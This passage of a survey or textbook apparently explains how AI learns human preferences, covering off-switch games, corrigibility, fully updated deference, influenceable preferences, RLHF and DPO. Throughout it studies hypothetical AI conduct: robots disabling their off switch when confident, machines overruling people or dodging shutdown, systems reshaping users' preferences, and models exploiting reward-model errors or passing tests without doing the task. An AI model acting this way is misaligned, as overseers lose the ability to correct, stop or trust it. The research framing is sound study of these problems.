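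Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her. The robot infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5, plans for the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

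Making two staples leads to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ). Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between roughly 0.45 and 0.55 (41/92 and 51/92). Someone working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

The researchers also tested teaching on a grid, with a simulated person and a robot that used maximum entropy IRL. A person who only maximised her reward went to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. A person who was teaching visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, teaching gave the robot a much better idea of what to do. The robot learned best from a teacher when it assumed moderate noise in her choices, because if it assumed none, too many reward functions led to the same path.

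*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on how much a robot can learn from a person's action if she isn't trying to teach it, even if she never makes mistakes. Suppose a dinner guest is equally likely to be a vegan or to like everything, and one of the three dishes is vegan. A vegan always orders that dish, and a guest who likes all three equally orders it a third of the time. If the guest orders it, the probability that she is vegan rises to 75%, and assuming she is more rational cannot raise it further. The paper proposes that the robot instead interpret her actions as those of someone who wants it to understand her. It gives conditions under which one round of this reasoning is enough to recover an optimal solution to the whole game.

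A person and a machine without an agreed strategy must learn to cooperate as they go. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient algorithms for doing this over repeated games. In the long run, the pair earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. Guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The guarantee holds when the person also follows an algorithm, which real people may not do.

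### The off-switch game

Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running assumes that the machine is sure of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to examine what happens when the machine is unsure. In the game, a robot can bypass its off switch and carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or tell a person about the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

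Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to the plan being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to its being worth −10.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | | 0 |
| Waits, and she always decides correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Waits, and she errs with probability e | 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 | 6 − 10e |

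Waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide is best because the robot can learn from her decision whether the plan is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

This robot is an expected utility maximiser in the strict sense. It is cautious because it is uncertain about what she wants, not because it chooses as people do, so the game is not evidence that learning preferences makes a machine's choices more human-like.

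### How far to trust the person

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the person becomes less reliable. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. At 50% it is worth only 1, so the robot bypasses its switch.

The robot's confidence in its plan matters as much as her reliability. If the probability that the plan is good is p, and p is above one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. So waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning that her chance of misjudging the plan is smaller than the chance that the plan is bad. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan will wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. If it is completely sure, it has no reason to wait for anyone who ever errs.

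Sometimes this is the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But the robot's decision depends on its model of the person, which may be wrong, and it will treat a competent adult like the toddler if it underestimates her.

They also studied a person who follows the Boltzmann formula, and so errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next-best option is

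σ² × (her sensitivity) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot)

Her sensitivity is how quickly the chance that she allows a plan rises with the plan's value, averaged over the robot's belief about that value. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. If she tends to stop good plans and allow bad ones, her sensitivity is negative and waiting is never worthwhile.

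Later papers varied the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) considered people with limited rationality and again found that a machine must be uncertain about the person's utility to leave its off switch alone, though this uncertainty is not sufficient.

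*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) undermines the most reassuring result. If the person and the machine each see only part of the situation, the machine may have a reason to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, she may sensibly stop a good plan because she hasn't seen test results that the machine has.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible would leave it of little use. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

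### Treating a stated objective as evidence

Engineers still write reward functions by hand, and a machine can treat these as evidence of what people want too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't consider that the robot might come across lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally gives lava whatever value the formula happens to produce, and may drive into it.

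*Inverse reward design* asks what she could have meant, given the environment she had in mind. It applies the Boltzmann formula to the act of writing a reward function:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

The designer is likely to write a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Since that environment contains no lava, she would be equally likely to write the same function whether touching lava truly carried a penalty of 100 or a bonus of 100. The robot can infer a good deal about grass and dirt but nothing about lava, so it remains uncertain about the things she never considered.

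The researchers tested the method on grid maps with lava on 5% of the squares. In the harder tests, the robot had only 50 sensor readings for each square and no lava detector. It entered the lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

The inference alone would not have kept the robot out of the lava. Suppose a lava square is equally likely to be worth −3, 0 or +3. The average is 0, so an expected utility maximiser that cannot find out more treats the square as neutral and crosses it. In the off-switch game, uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour because the robot can still learn from the person's decision. Here the robot had nobody to consult, so the researchers made it plan for the worst reward function in a sample drawn from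 its probability distribution. In this example, that means treating lava as worth −3.

This robot plans for the worst case instead of maximising expected utility, which makes it an exception among the machines in this section. But its caution comes from a planning rule that the researchers chose, not from anything it learned from a person. The rule would also make the robot miss benefits, since it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as firmly as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the engineer would work better, and an expected utility maximiser has a reason to ask.

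### AssistanceZero

Early assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In it, a person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are over 20,000 possible actions. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it takes the building further from it.

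The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because it knew nothing about the plan before training and so placed most of its blocks wrongly. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

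AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. That search depends on what will happen next and how good it will be. Both are unknown here, so a neural network predicts what the person will do next and which block belongs in each place. The search then uses those predictions to look for actions with a high expected reward.

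The first tests used a simulated person and houses that the assistant had not met in training.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Training also requires a model of the person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two assumed that people are rational or approximately Boltzmann-rational. These models finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation with planning. The researchers chose one of these models, which finished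 26% of a house in three minutes.

They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained first to predict what people do and then to imitate an expert helper, which is roughly how companies begin training language models. With a simulated person, the imitator built about 3% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26%. Sixteen people also built a house alone and with each of three helpers, in varying order, and rated the helpers from 1 to 5. The imitator scored 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and a human expert 4.0. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. If AssistanceZero had built a wall too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

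This is the strongest evidence so far that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. The task suits them, though, because the plan never changes and the program can measure progress exactly. The researchers also did not compare AssistanceZero with the full method used to train language models on people's judgements of their answers, because that method was hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. AssistanceZero benefits from a realistic model of how people build, but uses it to predict the person's actions, not to choose its own.

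### Asking or acting

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language-model assistants. Its system, REVOIR, lists several possible meanings of a user's request and gives each a weight. It then estimates whether the answer to a question would improve the result enough to justify the burden on the user.

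Suppose an assistant is 60% sure what a request means. Getting it right earns 10 points, getting it wrong earns 0, and asking a question first subtracts 1. Acting at once earns 6 points on average, and asking first earns 9. But if the user can correct a mistake afterwards with a loss of only 2 points, acting at once earns an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8, or 9.2, and the assistant should not ask.

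In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained in when to ask questions. REVOIR needed no training and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a system that always asked. In a separate question-answering test where users could correct the assistant, REVOIR often correctly predicted that a question would not help. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned, whether or not a question would have helped. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results do not show how well REVOIR infers what real people want.

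### If the machine's model is wrong

The off-switch theorems assume that the machine reasons from a correct model. Carey (2017) showed how much they depend on this assumption in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In his example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The person knows θ and gives the machine instructions. But there is a one-in-ten chance that a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

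Under the faulty formula, the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so nothing the person tells the machine about θ can change its decision. If θ is 1, which happens 5% of the time, she loses 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5 points, and she can't make that up elsewhere because she never gains more than 2.

An off switch that the machine can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty formula always gives continuing a higher value than stopping. Programming the machine to obey every shutdown command works better, because the human can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it does something else. This gives the game an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can take a route where the shutdown command is unavailable, it will. Rewarding the machine for shutting down also fails, because a machine with the correct formula would then shut down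 as well.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, had already studied one kind of wrong model and were more hopeful. They found that a robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant factors. Designers who want to err on the side of obedience should therefore include too many factors rather than too few. A robot with a suitable way of estimating preferences can also detect that its model is incomplete. It should nearly always obey a person's first order, so if it calculates that it should disobey, it can infer that something is missing and become more obedient.

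Such checks rely on other parts of the model being right. Carey gives the example of a machine that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly and passes the check, but then takes the bad action forever, even if the good action was shutting down.

Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that it works even if the rest of the program is full of errors. The machine would also need to have no reason to remove the module. Carey thinks this is feasible within an assistance game, but he does not show how to do it. His criticism seems right within its scope, since uncertainty about θ protects people from mistakes that the designers allowed for, and people most need an off switch when the designers have overlooked something.

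### When the machine has learned enough

Even with a correct model, a machine that keeps learning will eventually have little left to learn from the person. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the problem as the institute's reply to Russell's group at Berkeley.

The difficulty can arise before the robot has finished learning. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game can also disable the switch, study the person until it knows whether she would like the plan, and then decide. If the study always gives the right answer, this option is worth 6. Waiting for her decision is also worth 6 if she never errs, but only 5 if she errs 10% of the time. In the latter case, an expected utility maximiser would disable the switch and study her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues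 recognised this possibility in *The Off-Switch Game*, but in their model the person's decision is the robot's only source of information.

Making the machine unable to learn from people would not help, since it would then have no reason to defer to them either.

One reply is that a machine which knows exactly what people want may still lack facts that they have. A robot that understands its owner's wishes perfectly may not know that the bridge ahead has collapsed, so it should stop when she tells it to. The machine therefore has a reason to defer for as long as people know relevant things it doesn't, which may not be long if it is very capable.

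Another reply is to accept the conclusion. Milli and colleagues argue that in the long term robots should decide intelligently when to obey, because a robot with a perfect model can always do better than one that obeys blindly. If the machine has learned what people want, it helps a mistaken person by overruling her.

The danger is that the machine may have become certain of something false. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a hypothetical machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people about the colour but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips. Skalse and Abate showed that a slightly wrong model of how people choose can lead to a badly wrong reward function, so a machine could reach this state even after much careful observation.

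### Preferences that the machine changes

An assistance game fixes the person's preferences, θ, at the start, but people's preferences change, and machines can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommendation system shows him one, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Over three steps, the ratings add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him.

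Using Bob's original preferences throughout fixes this in his case. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever changed his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A machine that serves his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

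Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a serious weakness in each.

| Whose judgement the machine serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to turn her into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | She may be unable to change her mind |
| The judgement she would have had without the machine | The machine cannot help her to improve on it |
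| The person's at each moment, but without altering how her preferences develop | The machine often has to do nothing |
| The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the machine is less capable |
| That of one version of her, chosen by the designers | The designers have to decide which version is right |
| That of every version she could become, each of which must be at least as happy as without the machine | The machine may have to do nothing |

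Planning further ahead does not solve the problem in general. A system that plans many steps ahead can predict that it will eventually lose the user's trust if it shows her clickbait, but it also has time to benefit from changing her preferences.

The same calculation can describe good influence as well as bad. If Bob were a reluctant pupil and the system a tutor that got him to love mathematics, most people would approve. Deciding which influence is good, like separating preferences from mistakes, requires a value judgement that cannot be derived from the data. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that machines may be able to help people in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count, because people already help each other without one.

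## Learning from comparisons: the method used on language models

Developers of language models use a narrower kind of evidence than most of the methods above. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they ask people to compare outputs, fit a *reward model* that predicts the comparisons, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This is roughly an assistance game in which the person can only say which output she prefers.

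### From backflips to chatbots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach machines behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate. Their best-known example is a simulated hopping robot that does backflips. It is unclear how to write a reward function for a backflip, so a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. The system repeatedly fitted a reward model to these choices while the robot practised to raise its score under the current version of the model.

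Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. On eight standard simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward function. On seven Atari games, training with 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. Across these tasks, people judged less than 1% of what the machines did.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. In tests where a program replaced the rater and gave all its judgements at the start, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies never ended.

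Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to the language model GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons, they made its stories more cheerful or more vividly descriptive, and raters preferred the results to the original model's text at least 86% of the time. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then used it to turn GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, in three steps:

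1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to score well on the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts.

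Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT's training combines two approaches in three steps. The first step is imitation learning, and the other two are inferring a reward function and optimising for it.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn comparisons into scores, the reward model needs a choice model. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry* formula:

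P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1. If A's reward is higher by 2, a rater chooses it 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If raters chose A over B in 88 comparisons out of 100, the fitted reward for A is about 2 higher than for B.

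Real raters sometimes press the wrong button, however large the gap between the two options, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of responses were random. Under that assumption, raters pick the worse option 5% of the time even in the most one-sided comparison.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The third step does not simply maximise the reward model's score. The usual objective is

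average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a *reference model*, usually the one from the first step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero if the model has not changed. The weight λ sets how much a given departure from the reference model costs. (Most papers write this weight as β, but it has nothing to do with how reliably people choose.)

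The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the language model may exploit errors in the reward model. A reward model is accurate only for text similar to what its raters saw, and Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep GPT-2's output similar to that text. They also relied on it to keep the stories coherent, since they had asked raters only about style.

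This objective has an exact solution:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r(answer)/λ)

Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer 10% of the time, and its reward is 2 points higher than every alternative's. At λ = 1, the formula multiplies the answer's weight by e², or about 7.4. That raises the weight from 0.1 to 0.74, while the alternatives' total stays at 0.9, so the answer's probability becomes 0.74/1.64, or about 45%.

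| λ | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9999% |

At λ = 1, the best policy gives the better answers only 45% of the time, because a larger change to the model would add more in penalty than in reward. Always giving the better answer would earn 2 points minus a penalty of log(10), or 2.3, for a total of −0.3. Leaving the model unchanged earns 0.2, and the 45% policy earns 0.49.

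When λ is large, the system mostly copies the reference model, which learned from text that people wrote. As λ approaches zero, the system becomes an expected utility maximiser whose utility function is the reward model. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the solution as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. They argue that pure maximisation would be a mistake even with a perfect reward model, because a language model that only produced the single best text would lose its variety.

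The solution is also a Boltzmann choice rule with β equal to 1/λ, except that options start with the reference model's probabilities instead of equal ones. A trained model can therefore look like a noisy human chooser, but the developers set λ, and the reward model's estimates of how often raters err do not determine it. Even if the raters were careless, a tiny λ would produce a model that almost always gives the top-scoring answer.

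The penalty is a limited safeguard because it bounds how far a model moves but not in which direction (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026). Suppose the reference model gives a worthless answer one time in a thousand, and the reward model overrates that answer by 8 points. At λ = 1, a model trained to the exact solution would give that answer 75% of the time.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the solution also works backwards. If a model is optimal for some reward function, that function can be read off from how the model's probabilities differ from the reference model's:

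r(answer) = λ log(π(answer)/π_ref(answer)) + a constant for each prompt

In the example above, the better answer went from 10% to 45%, and the alternatives together went from 90% to 55%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.5 and −0.5, and their difference is the original advantage of 2. The constant cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the language model to the comparisons in one step. If raters preferred A to B, training raises the probability of A relative to B, compared with the reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, which makes training simpler and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). In Rafailov and colleagues' tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters,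 DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short conversations.

DPO makes the same assumptions as RLHF about how people choose, although it resembles imitation learning in adjusting the policy directly. If the raters are biased, DPO trains the policy to reproduce their bias.

### Whose preferences the reward model learns

Ouyang and colleagues said they had matched InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their roughly 40 contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general. Pairs of contractors agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. When the researchers left one group of contractors at a time out of the training data, the reward model correctly predicted that group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors it had learned from.

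The level of agreement has at least two explanations. Perhaps everyone has the same values and picks the better answer 84% of the time. Or perhaps nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% the other. Both would produce agreement of about 73%, and the Bradley–Terry formula treats them identically.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what mood she is in, or which instructions she was following. They proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

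Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Suppose 80% of its users come from well-off families and find information about grants for poorer students a slight nuisance, worth −1. For the other 20% it is worth +10. The average value is +1.2, so a system that maximised average benefit would include the information. But including it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.4 points below leaving it out. This happens even though every user answered accurately, because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, though the ranking is correct if hidden context acts like the same random noise on every answer. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous,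 since it would favour people with the most extreme preferences.

Aggregation also hides inconsistency. Suppose three raters rank three answers from best to worst, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences are intransitive, but the reward model gives all three answers the same score. Because it has to assign one number to each answer, its rankings are transitive however inconsistent the raters' preferences are.

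Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the effects of hidden context using a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content.

| Reward model trained on | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
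|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, predicting a range of scores and using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, in which the model predicts a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution suggests that raters applied different standards. Predicting the distribution did not help by itself, since the average score favoured the harmful response 32.1% of the time. The improvement came from judging each response by a score near the bottom of its range, a cautious rule that the researchers chose and did not learn from the raters. They tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

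### Raters' habits and beliefs

Raters also take shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons to train GPT-2 to summarise articles, and it learned mostly to copy out whole sentences. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones. They had been instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, so the model may have learned to copy because that passed the test.

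Other errors come from what raters believe about the machine. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives badly, it may go off the cliff by following her preference.

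Researchers recruited 259 people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one video showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, both legal. Beforehand, some participants saw the car drive well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw neither. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than did those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the person who saw the crash favoured caution more is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video beforehand. The analysis included only answers that participants were extremely confident about.

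In a grid-world simulation, Dandekar and colleagues measured how such beliefs affect an agent's score. An agent that always moved as intended scored 7.9 points when the simulated rater knew this, but only 3.5 when the rater thought half of its moves were random. An agent that really did move at random half the time got its best score, −7.4, with a rater who knew this, and −8.5 with one who assumed it had perfect control. But an agent that moved at random 10% of the time did best with a rater who believed it never did. The researchers advise showing raters representative examples of what the current system does before asking for preferences.

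### Varying the assumed rationality of raters

Lowering β for every rater does not correct for bias. If three raters in four choose the wrong answer, the fitted reward gap is log(3)/β in favour of that answer. A lower β makes the gap larger, and no positive β reverses it.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose giving each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

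β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. Suppose three biased choices each get a β of 0.1 and one sound choice gets 0.9. The three add up to only 0.3, so the sound answer ends up with the higher reward despite being outvoted.

The researchers, from Oxford and Brown University, used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. They simulated human raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. A small language model trained on this data with β fixed at 1 answered correctly 1.8% of the time. With a separate β for each comparison, it reached 67.6%, compared with 42.4% before this training. It still reached 53.5% when biased choices outnumbered correct ones by five to one.

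The method's gain over fixed β depends on how accurately the judge detects each bias. The gain was above 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, and at most 1 point for the four where its accuracy was below 55%. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide that people did not mean what they said. That risk is greater for questions of taste or politics than for the questions tested, which had right answers. The language model's standard for what counts as a bias is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

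*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses another way of varying rationality, for robot arms. If a person's demonstrations show that she paid little attention to how close the arm came to people, the robot tells her so, asks her to focus on that distance, and shows her two movements to compare. It then interprets her answer with β set to zero for everything else. In simulation, these targeted questions beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. A user study found that the explanations also helped. Because the person corrects the gap in her demonstrations herself, nobody has to guess afterwards which of her answers to discount.

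### Rewards that a program can check

Much of current training does not use human preferences. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks whether a mathematics answer is right or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that this check takes almost no computation, gives the same score every time, and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. It recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible and keeping reward models for things like open-ended helpfulness. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning used only checkable rewards, because every prompt had an unambiguous test and a reward model would have added noise.

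These checks are hand-written reward functions, which IRL was meant to replace. They suit tasks where people can define success exactly, but they bring back the King Midas problem, because code that passes the tests without doing what it was meant to do still gets the full reward.

The penalty works differently when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as λ shrinks, the ideal solution approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed, so it becomes perfectly accurate and keeps the variety of correct answers. If the reference model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and is wrong the other half of the time, the probabilities of the correct answers rise to 20%, 44% and 36% in the limit.

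Real networks usually cannot represent that ideal exactly, and a small λ then favours accuracy over variety. In Dymetman's example, a policy that is right 98% of the time but nearly always gives the same answer beats one that is right 93% of the time and keeps the original mix of answers. This fits what several research groups have found, which is that models are more often right on a single attempt after such training, but may solve fewer problems than the base model when given many attempts.

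Some developers now set the penalty to zero, as *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) does, following other recent work. The objective then contains no reference to human writing. The model stays close to human writing only because training started there and stopped after a limited time.

Other methods combine the two kinds of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies training in which a judge checks each answer against a list of weighted criteria. For example, a medical answer might earn 5 points for recommending a doctor and 3 for naming the likely cause, and lose 4 for inventing a dose. An answer that recommends a doctor but invents a dose and doesn't name the cause would then score 1 out of a possible 8, or 0.125. *G3PO* (2026) ranks a model's answers to each prompt by a checker's correctness score and uses a preference score only to break ties, so an answer marked wrong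 never outranks one marked correct, however much people like it.

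## The argument that learned preferences make AI more human-like, premise by premise

Apart from imitation learning, nearly every method described so far ends with a machine that optimises something, such as a reward function or a reward model's score. That is awkward for anyone who hopes that learning from people will make machines less like optimisers. The hope depends on an argument with five steps:

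1. Many arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous assume that it will be a coherent maximiser of expected utility.
2. A system that learns from people takes on their preferences.
3. People's preferences and choices are not coherent.
4. So a system that learns from people will not be a coherent maximiser.
5. It will stay that way as it becomes more capable.

If every step holds, those arguments about danger do not apply to a machine that learned its preferences from people.

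None of the writers discussed below defends the whole argument, and some accept one step but reject another. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes the assumption in step 1 to criticise it. The usual reasoning is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can end up losing things it values for no gain. On this view, a capable AI would avoid such losses, so it will maximise expected utility, and probably also gather resources and resist shutdown. Thornley traces the claim about losses to a 2007 paper by Omohundro.

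In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) defend a version of step 2, proposing that a machine could absorb the values of the community around it, much as a child does. Step 3 has the most support. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that people depart from the theory systematically, not just at random, and that many everyday decisions are too complex for anyone to calculate the best option.

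Step 4 requires human incoherence to carry over to the machine, and none of these writers argues that it will. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, by the economist Naudé (2023), mentions attempts to build incoherence in deliberately by basing an AI agent's decisions on models from behavioural economics. But Naudé expects AI in general to resemble the rational agent of economics more than it resembles people.

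### What the machine takes on

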